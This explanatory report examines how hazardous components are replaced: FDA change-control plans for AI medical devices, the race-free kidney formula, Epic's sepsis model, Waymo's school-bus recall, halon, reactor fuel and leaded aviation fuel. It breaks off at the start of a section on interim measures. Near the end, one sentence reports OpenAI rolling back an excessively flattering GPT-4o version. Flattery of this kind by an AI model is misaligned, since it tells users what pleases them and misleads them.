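In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device often needs a regulator's permission before it can release a changed model. A driverless car company can install new driving software without prior permission, but the regulator can investigate it afterwards. In autumn 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated its whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known case of a new fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. A year later, the regulator was still investigating whether the update had worked.

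### When a changed medical model needs permission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that diagnoses disease. It had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes three routes to market. Most makers use the 510(k) route, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

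The route a device took to market also determines which later changes need a new submission. The maker of a 510(k) device must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters what the device is for. For high-risk devices, any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. For smaller changes, the maker only has to keep records.

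Retraining a diagnostic model can easily cross these thresholds, because it may change which patients the model flags. FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days and De Novo applications within 150, not counting days spent waiting for the maker's answers to its questions. A company that wanted to retrain its model every three months could therefore have an application under review almost all the time.

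### Approval in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker ask for permission once for a list of future changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any listed change without another submission, as long as it develops and tests the change as the plan prescribes. The Pentagon similarly saved time by accepting new versions from suppliers it had already accredited.

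FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It also gives the expected frequency of updates, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals.
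2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to The National Law Review. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. The guidance is advisory, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

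A plan can cover retraining on new data to make the model more accurate, as well as some changes to the inputs, such as using images from another manufacturer's scanner or adding a patient's age. In some cases it can allow use in a particular group of patients once the maker has enough data about them. But the device has to keep its intended use, and FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

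If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan and will probably need a new submission to release it at all. Selling it anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which is illegal.

The law also limits how far a series of small changes can move a class of devices away from what FDA has examined. Another company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version from before the changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

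*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. The new model had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that a test detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the test correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new model was not inferior to the old one in subgroups of patients.

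Few makers have used this option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only a minority of the AI devices authorised in 2024 documented a plan. The approach is also better suited to routine improvement than to replacing a hazardous component. A maker can plan to retrain on next year's scans, but usually doesn't know in advance which part will turn out to be dangerous or what will replace it. It could still prepare for foreseeable problems, for example by stating in the plan how it would remove an input that proved unreliable.

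### Taking race out of the kidney formula

The formula that most American laboratories used to estimate kidney function contained a factor for race. Removing the factor was a small change in arithmetic, but correcting its effects on transplant patients took more than two years.

Laboratories seldom measure kidney function directly. They measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and use a formula to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter. The 2009 version of the formula was

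estimate = 141 × min(*S*/*κ*, 1)^*α* × max(*S*/*κ*, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

where *S* is the creatinine level and *κ* and *α* are constants that differ between women and men. The last factor raised a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%, which made the kidneys look healthier.

American patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. The race factor multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, so it reached 20 only when the estimate without the factor had fallen to about 17.3. If the estimate without the factor was falling by 2 points a year, the factor delayed the start by about 16 months.

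On 23 September 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The same day, Inker and colleagues, who developed it, published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine comparing several formulas with direct measurements of kidney function.

| Formula | Median error for Black participants | Median error for other participants |
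|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula with the race factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Simply deleting the race factor would have nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients. The 2021 formula kept that error about as large as before but reversed its direction, and it made the estimates for everyone else less accurate. The task force chose this formula, although it was not more reliable on average, because it treated patients alike regardless of race. The task force also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, to make the estimates more accurate.

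The new formula was nearly a drop-in replacement for laboratories, since it uses the same blood test and no longer requires the patient's race. But each laboratory still had to change its own software, and doctors had to get used to estimates that shifted overnight without any change in the patient's kidneys.

The transplant system could move faster because one body writes its rules. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022, ten months after the recommendation. Some patients had already joined the list late because of the old formula, so from 5 January 2023 kidney transplant programmes had a year to search for Black candidates whose earlier test results would have qualified them sooner. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 people had been credited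 with extra waiting time, two years on average.

In this case, repairing past decisions took longer than agreeing on the replacement. The task force worked for about a year, the new rule followed ten months later, and the deadline for corrections came 17 months after that. A new formula changes only future estimates, just as a cleaned dataset changes only future models, so staff had to go through old records one patient at a time.

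### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, also supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test of it.

Wong and colleagues published that test in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. They applied the model to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis. Its score for ranking patients by risk was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

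Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In October of that year, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and had made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may alert them too late to be useful. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on data from its own patients before using it.

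About 16 months passed between the published test and the report on the revised model, though Epic may have started the revision before the test was published. Local training then requires separate qualification at each hospital, because a good result in one city doesn't show that a differently trained version works in another.

The time this takes depends on the size of the hospital. To estimate the share of sepsis cases the model catches to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 384 cases of sepsis if the true share is about half. At Michigan's rate of 6.6%, that means about 5,800 hospital stays. A hospital with 3,500 stays a month would have them in seven weeks, but one with 500 a month would need almost a year. Old records can shorten the wait if they contain everything the model uses, including exactly when each piece of information became available.

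A predetermined plan for an FDA-authorised device can cover local training, among other changes. FDA asks makers who want different versions in different places to specify which local conditions would justify a change. With such a plan, the maker would not need a separate submission for every hospital, but it would still have to do the tests.

### How a software recall works

A company can install driving software in a car without prior approval from American regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in when it suspects a defect. It can open a preliminary evaluation, demand information and push the company towards a recall. A company that finds a defect itself can also start a recall voluntarily.

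In either case the company files a report giving the number of affected vehicles, the safety risk, the dates of its main decisions and the remedy. It normally has to notify the owners too. NHTSA then follows the repairs through eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. The completion rate is the share of affected vehicles that have received the remedy. If problems continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, which investigates whether the remedy was good enough.

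Waymo owns all of its vehicles and updates their software itself, so it can fix every affected car before it files the recall report. An earlier recall covered cars that could hit chains and gates across a road. NHTSA records that Waymo had updated all 1,212 affected vehicles by 26 December 2024 but did not report the recall until 12 May 2025, 137 days later. By contrast, the Takata airbag recalls required mechanics to replace parts in tens of millions of cars, which owners first had to bring in.

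A fast update avoids the difficulty of getting many separate owners to adopt a change. But the completion rate counts installations, so it can reach 100% even if the new software doesn't solve the problem.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

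Waymo later traced the behaviour to one of its own updates. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long contained a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on. The feature had been harmless until a different part of the software changed, so testing only the changed part could easily have missed the problem.

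| Date | Days since the first known case | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | – | Waymo releases the faulty version, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | 0 | First known case |
| 17 October | 25 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | 38 | Waymo decides on an urgent update |
| 5 November | 44 | The update starts to reach the cars |
| 17 November | 56 | All affected cars have it |
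| 2 December | 71 | Waymo decides to make it a recall |
| 10 December | 79 | Waymo files the report, for 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | 410 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Recognising the pattern and preparing a correction took 38 of the first 56 days. Testing took no more than six days after the decision to release, and the rollout took 12. Regulatory approval added no time because Waymo didn't need it.

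The Austin school district in Texas has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so its record of violations is unusually detailed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November 2025, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

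The district argued that the update had failed, because five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the changes were in place. But some or all of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software, since the rollout ran until 17 November and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November. Waymo gave the district its assurance too early, on the day the rollout began.

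The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported on 5 December that Waymo would file a recall, but that it considered its update sufficient and would not suspend service. The recall did not change the cars, because they already had the update.

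### Did the update work?

Violations continued after every car had the new software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists new ones on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. In early December, Waymo took two cars to Austin and tested them for four hours with seven of the district's buses. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director says two or three more violations followed the test. Four hours is long enough to collect sensor data on different buses' lights, but far too short to measure how often a rare failure happens.

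The update seemed to help. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March 2026. Nineteen were for violations in the 12 weeks up to 14 November, so at most six came in the 13 or so school weeks after the rollout. The weekly rate fell by roughly 70%. If the update had made no difference and the cars had met buses equally often in both periods, the chance of so few later violations would be less than 1%. However, Waymo may have driven more or less in Austin during the second period, and the district has not published how often the cars met buses.

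Even after a 70% reduction, some cars still drive past children. An Austin police official told FOX 7 that about 98% of ticketed drivers didn't get a second ticket that semester, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet shares one driving system and meets far more buses than any single person does. The district had also ticketed other vehicles more than 7,000 times. A fair test would compare violations per bus encounter for Waymo and human drivers.

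*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, ten weeks without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Since the faulty version was still on the road, it made sense to release the update at once, but Waymo could have waited for this evidence before calling the update sufficient.

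The remaining violations probably have more than one cause. In its recall report, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August fault, although Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May 2025, three months before Waymo released the faulty version. Even a perfect fix for the August fault might not have prevented violations like these.

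The best-documented later case involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, reconstructs the violation of 12 January. The car stopped for the bus, ahead of any other vehicle, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Because the wrong answer came from the assistant, Waymo also had to look at how its staff handle such questions.

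NHTSA reopened the matter on 6 November 2026 with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The update could still have made incidents less frequent, since the period after it was much longer. Only about nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty version and the end of the rollout, while the query opened 50 weeks after the rollout ended. Even if the weekly number had fallen by four-fifths, more incidents could have occurred in the longer period, and Waymo's fleet was also growing.

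Outsiders can't settle the question because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times). If that is true, its later improvements may have fixed what the first update did not. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. NHTSA's query could end with a demand for another recall.

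Waymo handled another fault more cautiously. In spring 2026 some of its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, and the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. According to NHTSA, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo was recalling all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

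## What happened in other fields when no substitute passed the tests?

Aircraft still rely on ozone-damaging halon to suppress fires, more than 30 years after developed countries stopped making it. Some research reactors still run on uranium that could be used in a bomb, 48 years after the United States began converting them. Small piston-engine aircraft still usually use leaded fuel. In all three cases, substitutes replaced the hazardous component in the easier uses but not in the hardest ones. Some substitutes failed the main performance test, while others passed it but had problems with weight, workers' health or paint damage.

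### Halon in cargo holds

The bromine in halon 1301 puts out fires by interrupting the chemical reactions that keep them burning, but it also destroys ozone when the gas reaches the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, limited halons. Developed countries stopped producing and importing new halon 1301 in 1994, and production worldwide ended in 2010, according to the fire-safety consultancy Jensen Hughes. Aircraft have since relied on gas recovered from old equipment.

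Aircraft have used halon in lavatory waste bins, handheld extinguishers, engines and cargo holds. Substitutes are already in service for lavatories and handheld extinguishers. According to the *Halon Decision Guide* from H3R Aviation, which sells extinguishers, aircraft that received their first airworthiness certificate on or after 31 December 2018 need a halon-free handheld model. Engines and cargo holds still depend on halon. The *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), from the experts who advise the Montreal Protocol's member countries, described their situation as unchanged in May 2026.

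Halon is hard to replace in aircraft cargo holds because the crew can't fight a fire there by hand. One bottle of halon suppresses the fire. A second then releases gas slowly to make up for leaks, which keeps the fire under control for the rest of the flight. A replacement has to do both jobs without adding much weight.

Regulators and industry wrote a minimum performance standard for fire suppression systems in cargo holds. It originally included four test fires: loose cargo, cargo in containers, a burning liquid and an exploding aerosol can. Three chemicals, HFC-125, 2-BTP and FK-5-1-12, failed the aerosol test. At concentrations too low to suppress a fire, they increased the pressure from the explosion. Concentrations in a hold could be that low while the gas is still spreading or after some of it has leaked out.

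After about two decades of work, two systems have passed the fire tests. One mixes 2-BTP, which had failed alone, with carbon dioxide. It needs twice as much agent and twice as many pipes as a halon system. ICCAIA, which represents manufacturers, estimates that it adds 100 kg to a regional aircraft and up to 500 kg to a long-haul one. The other system sprays a fine water mist and then fills the hold with nitrogen. It weighs five to six times as much as a halon system and needs protection against freezing. Development of this system has stopped, according to *The Challenge of Halon Replacement*, a 2025 request from ICCAIA and the groups representing airline pilots (IFALPA) and business aviation (IBAC).

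The 2-BTP mixture is also more toxic than halon. Too much 2-BTP can make the heart dangerously sensitive, and too much carbon dioxide can suffocate people. In ICCAIA's tests on a wide-body aircraft, hardly any of either gas reached the cabin. But when the system discharged on the ground, both gases exceeded their safety thresholds inside the hold and at its door for two to three minutes. A baggage handler or mechanic working there would be at serious risk, and the industry has not yet agreed on safeguards.

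The extra weight makes aircraft burn more fuel. ICCAIA estimates that this adds about 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year for Airbus aircraft. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the more than 900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that aviation emits worldwide each year. The added emissions are a weak reason to keep halon, although the weight also costs airlines money on every flight.

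These drawbacks do not mean that the systems fail to control a fire. Under guidance from the treaty's member countries, an acceptable alternative must also be commercially available, environmentally sound, economically viable, safe to use and easy to service. When the industry says that no acceptable alternative exists, it is judging the two systems by all of these criteria.

### Changing requirements and a missed deadline

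ICCAIA presents the fifth test fire as a further difficulty. It combines several other fuels with lithium-ion batteries, which can overheat and cause neighbouring batteries to do the same. But ICCAIA and IFALPA's *Aircraft Halon Replacement* (2022) had already reported that two agents passed the standard, including a newly defined fire with multiple fuels. If that was the same test, lithium batteries can't explain why the leading candidates are late, although they make it harder for a new candidate to qualify.

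Environmental law poses a different kind of threat to 2-BTP, one that better firefighting performance cannot remove. PFAS are a large family of fluorine compounds that persist in the environment, and several governments want to restrict them. 2-BTP contains a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached, which makes it a PFAS under the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and under the European Union's proposed restriction, but not under the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rule on reporting PFAS. A manufacturer could therefore spend years certifying a system that it may later be unable to sell in Europe.

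Many halon-free handheld extinguishers have the same problem because they contain 2-BTP. ICCAIA says the only way to avoid PFAS in them currently is to go back to halon. It warns that lawmakers could turn these finished replacements into regrettable substitutions.

It is debatable how serious this threat is. At a treaty meeting in July 2026, a member of the UN panel said the panel knew of only two broad PFAS definitions that had already been adopted and could affect such substances, both in US states (according to the record published by UNEP). TEAP also reports that in 2026 the EPA listed the 2-BTP mixture as acceptable, under certain conditions, for cargo holds and engines. The listing covers only the chemical, so a manufacturer would still have to get the complete system certified in an aircraft.

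In 2016, the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, called for a deadline in about 2024, which became 28 November 2024. The rule applies only to new aircraft types, so manufacturers can keep building current models with halon.

In July 2022, ICCAIA and IFALPA wrote that meeting the deadline "seems achievable". They had assessed nine possible systems from seven developers and found no "showstoppers". They expected every substitute to be heavier than halon and warned about PFAS rules. Three years later, the industry called the deadline technically unattainable and gave weight and PFAS among its main reasons. It had known about both in 2022, so they can't be the whole explanation.

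Engineers rate new technology on a scale of nine readiness levels. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions close to those of real use. The 2-BTP mixture reached that level in 2024, after about ten years of development, but level 7 is several years behind schedule. ICCAIA blames "multiple factors" for the delay. The industry asked for a new cut-off of 31 December 2035, eleven years after the old one, and said an entirely new system might need up to ten more years.

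ICAO's member states did not grant that date at their Assembly in autumn 2025. According to ICAO, the committee that handled the request wanted more research and an assessment of the remaining halon before a decision. The resolution directs ICAO's governing Council to propose a new cut-off, but it also repeats the old instruction to require replacement from about 2024. The industry had hoped for a decision by the next Assembly, due in 2028.

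Most of this history comes from the aviation industry, which wants more time. Adam Chattaway, a member of the UN panel, gave a less sympathetic account in July 2026. He told the treaty's delegates that the 2-BTP mixture was the only serious alternative and that the industry was still unwilling to commit the substantial resources needed to develop it. Both accounts may be right, because a company has little reason to spend heavily on a product that regulators might restrict, especially while it can keep selling aircraft that use halon.

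### How long the halon will last

The date when halon runs out may be a firmer deadline than those set by regulators. TEAP has made several estimates of when that will happen. In the table, "available" halon is halon that its current owners don't need for continuing uses.

| Year of estimate | Total halon 1301, tonnes | Available, tonnes | Supply runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
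| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

Between 2015 and 2022 the total stock fell by 18%, while the available part fell by half. The two losses were almost equal in tonnes because owners use the available part to refill systems in aircraft and oil facilities that leak or go off. Aircraft lose halon through false alarms, leaks and maintenance as well as fires. In TEAP's more plausible scenarios, aviation loses very roughly a tenth of its installed halon each year.

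The 2026 estimate moved the latest likely date forward by ten years and left the earliest almost unchanged. A working group of ICCAIA supplied the figures for halon in aircraft, so the estimate isn't fully independent of the industry. But the panel set the loss rates so that total emissions matched its older model, which has agreed well with measurements of halon in the atmosphere.

An earlier study estimated that breaking up old ships would yield 200 to 300 tonnes of halon 1301 a year, but recent data from Bangladesh and India show only 22 tonnes over three years. TEAP found that the cylinders often disappear before a ship reaches the breaking yard. Some owners keep them as spares for their other ships, thieves take some, and some ports require ships to remove them. Halon becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, which encourages people to keep it.

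Airlines could run short of halon before the law requires them to stop using it. The industry wants a cut-off at the end of 2035, which is in the middle of the period when halon is likely to run out. The European Union's end date for existing aircraft, 2040, is after that period.

The Montreal Protocol lets its member countries allow new production of a banned substance for an essential use if society needs it for health or safety, no acceptable alternative exists and recycled stocks are too small. For halon, countries would have to estimate how much they need each year, and TEAP, the Protocol's technical panel, doubts that every country could do so for civil aviation. The aviation industry is still studying whether to ask for an exemption.

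The treaty's members discussed the problem in November 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) attributes the continued use of halon in aircraft to a lack of effective alternatives. The members asked TEAP to work with ICAO on better estimates and encouraged governments to ease restrictions on trade in recycled halon. They discussed the problem again in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The trade publication Refindustry reported that the July talks covered a possible extension of halon use in civil aviation for up to 50 years. The supply would run out before the end of a 50-year extension under all of TEAP's estimates, so an extension that long would make sense only with new production.

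### Research reactors and highly enriched uranium

In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert research reactors to a safer fuel. These reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many of them ran on highly enriched uranium, in which about 93% of the atoms were uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Anyone who stole enough of it could try to make a bomb. The safer fuel, low-enriched uranium, contains less than 20% uranium-235, which makes it impractical for a weapon.

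The difficulty is that a reactor core has a fixed size. Reactor fuel usually consists of thin plates, and a plate of low-enriched fuel must contain more uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235:

required uranium density = old density × (old enrichment / new enrichment)

Keeping the same amount of uranium-235 when enrichment drops from 93% to 19.75%, the usual target, means packing 4.7 times as much uranium into the same space. A reactor needs slightly more than that, because the added uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons.

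Reactors whose fuel plates held little uranium could convert to low-enriched fuel early. The University of Michigan's Ford Nuclear Reactor began running on a full core of it in 1981, three years after the programme started. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a uranium-silicide fuel with up to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, and reactors in many countries then converted to it.

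The most powerful research reactors would need far denser fuel to run on low-enriched uranium. FRM II, a reactor near Munich, has a small core, and the densest part of its fuel contains 3 grams of highly enriched uranium per cubic centimetre. The formula gives about 14 grams for a low-enriched version, almost three times the limit of the silicide fuel. Its 2003 licence required the reactor to reduce the enrichment of its fuel to 50% or less by the end of 2010. The authorities later extended the deadline to the end of 2018, but no suitable fuel was ready by then either.

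Engineers turned to alloys of uranium and molybdenum. They first scattered grains of the alloy through aluminium, which allows a density of about 8 grams per cubic centimetre. In test reactors in 2003 and 2004, some fuel plates made this way swelled much more than expected. The alloy had reacted with the aluminium and formed a layer that could not hold the gas from the splitting atoms. Swelling is dangerous because it narrows the cooling water channels between the plates. Adding silicon to the aluminium and coating the grains reduced the reaction, but each change required another round of tests.

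A solid foil of the alloy has less contact with aluminium and contains more than 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, enough even for FRM II. But it is harder to manufacture. It is also slow to qualify, because developers have to test small plates, then full-size plates and finally complete fuel assemblies. Each sample spends months in a reactor and then has to cool before technicians can cut it open behind shielding. Reactor engineers may therefore wait years for the result of one experiment, whereas a chatbot's developers can run thousands of test questions overnight.

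The US National Academies reviewed the programme in 2016, in *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors*. They counted 74 civilian research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium or planned to, and reported that the most demanding American ones would probably not finish converting until about 2035. The lack of a substitute fuel was not the only obstacle, since more than 40% of the 74 reactors were in Russia, where conversion was not a high priority.

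By 2023, more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants worldwide had converted or closed, according to the US government. Closures remove the hazard, but they don't show that a replacement works. The Pentagon could likewise meet its deadline for removing Claude without a working replacement, by having some staff go back to Excel. The high-performance American reactors had still not converted as of 2026. At one of them, the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Tennessee, engineers have gone back to the older silicide fuel and are redesigning the core around it. This may save time because they already know how silicide behaves and how to make it.

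### Leaded aviation gasoline

Piston engines can suffer from knock, in which part of the fuel explodes too early. Severe knock can destroy an engine in flight. A lead compound prevents knock cheaply, so the standard aviation gasoline still contains up to 0.56 grams of lead per litre. The United States banned leaded petrol for road cars from 1996 but not for aircraft, which now account for about 70% of the lead that enters the country's air. Lead is particularly harmful to children's brains, and in October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health.

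Many aircraft never needed leaded fuel, because their low-compression engines can run on unleaded gasoline with a lower octane rating, which a Swedish company has sold since 1991. The rest need 100-octane fuel. By a common industry estimate, they make up about 30% of the American fleet but burn about 70% of the fuel, so most lead emissions would remain even if every other aircraft switched to unleaded.

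In 2011 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a target of 2018 for an unleaded fuel that most piston-engine aircraft could use. It invited candidates in 2014 and received 17 formulations. Two advanced to full testing in 2016, but neither became a replacement for the whole fleet. In 2022 the FAA and the industry set a new goal of ending the use of leaded aviation gasoline in the United States by the end of 2030.

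General Aviation Modifications Inc. (GAMI), a small firm in Oklahoma, had separately spent more than a decade seeking approval for its own 100-octane fuel, G100UL. In September 2022 the FAA approved it for every spark-ignition piston engine in its database and for the aeroplanes that use them. Aircraft owners needed only some paperwork and new labels to switch, so in theory G100UL was a drop-in replacement.

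In June 2024 Cirrus, which makes light aircraft, told owners that it did not approve the unleaded fuel G100UL and was concerned about its effect on fuel tank sealant. It also warned that using the fuel might affect engine warranties. Sales began at Reid-Hillview Airport in California later that year, and some owners then reported stained or peeling paint and leaking tanks. GAMI, the fuel's developer, replied that these aircraft had old or badly applied paint and sealant, which other fuels could also damage.

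The FAA approved G100UL after deciding that aircraft could fly safely on it, but others wanted different evidence. Manufacturers and owners also wanted to know what the fuel would do to decades-old sealants, rubber and paint. Many fuel distributors wanted a specification agreed by ASTM, an organisation in which producers, engine makers and users vote on standards, but GAMI had chosen not to seek one. In 2025 a California judge refused to make fuel sellers switch to G100UL under an earlier settlement, ruling that it was not yet commercially available.

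Unleaded fuels with lower octane ratings have also caused trouble. The University of North Dakota, which has one of the largest training fleets in the country, switched to a 94-octane unleaded fuel in mid-2023. Its engines did not need 100 octane, so the fuel looked like an easy replacement. After about four months, mechanics found that exhaust valves were wearing into their seats, and the university went back to leaded fuel. The university noticed the wear early because its aircraft fly many hours and its mechanics measure the valves regularly. A private owner who flies 50 hours a year might have taken much longer to find it.

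Another supplier, Swift Fuels, is getting its 100-octane fuel, 100R, approved in stages. In 2024 the FAA approved it for some versions of one aircraft, the Cessna 172. Staged approval limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, but the owners of the most demanding engines have to wait longest.

Leaded gasoline is still the ordinary fuel for these engines in 2026. A 2024 US law requires most airports that sold it in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they can offer an unleaded fuel that the FAA has approved for nearly all piston aircraft and that meets an industry standard. For airports in Alaska, the date is 2032. California will ban sales of leaded aviation gasoline from 2031. That leaves the industry four years from the end of 2026 to agree on a fuel and distribute it, less time than G100UL has already spent in development and dispute.

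### The hardest use sets the end date

The table counts years from the decision to replace the component. Dating that decision takes some judgement, especially for aviation gasoline, where researchers were looking for unleaded fuels well before the FAA set its target.

| Case and starting point | First replacement in use | Most of the hazardous use replaced | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halon in aircraft, from the 1987 treaty | About 24 years, for lavatories in new aircraft | Not yet | 53 years in the EU, if the 2040 end date holds |
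| Highly enriched reactor fuel, from the 1978 programme | 3 years | Roughly 38 years, counting closed reactors | At least 57 years |
| Leaded aviation gasoline in the US, from the 2011 target | 13 years, for a 100-octane fuel on sale at an airport | Not yet | 19 years, or 21 in Alaska, if the law's dates hold |

The figures in the last column are plans or forecasts, and all three fields have missed earlier dates. The three cases are also a biased sample, because people write about replacements that drag on and tend to forget the ones that went smoothly. They show how long replacement can take when no substitute has qualified for the hardest use, but they are little help in estimating how long the average replacement takes.

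In each field, substitutes were much more likely to succeed in easy uses than in hard ones. The model of repeated attempts in the first section illustrates how this affects a schedule. Suppose a component has ten uses. In nine of them every candidate passes, so replacement takes 28 weeks. In the tenth only one candidate in ten passes, so replacement takes 118 weeks on average. The mean is 37 weeks, and after 28 weeks the project looks 90% complete, but the component will probably remain in service for another year and three-quarters.

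Progress on the easy uses therefore does not reliably predict when the last use will be replaced. Replacing lavatory extinguishers gave little indication of how long cargo holds would take, and the Ford reactor's quick conversion gave little indication of how long FRM II would take. A company that has built one language model into a dozen products could misjudge its timeline in the same way if it starts with the simplest product. Testing candidates on the most demanding product first would show much sooner whether it has a replacement for all of them.

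## What protects people while the replacement is not ready?

An interim measure lowers the risk from a hazardous component while the component is still in use or its replacement is unproven. Operators have mainly used four: restricting who may use the component, sending risky requests to a weaker system, running the old and new components together, and installing a fresh copy of the old one. These measures can give operators extra months or years to make the replacement, but each leaves some of the danger in place.

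Some hazards have simpler remedies. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. Programmers can open pickle files with software that blocks hidden code from running.

### Restricting who may use the part

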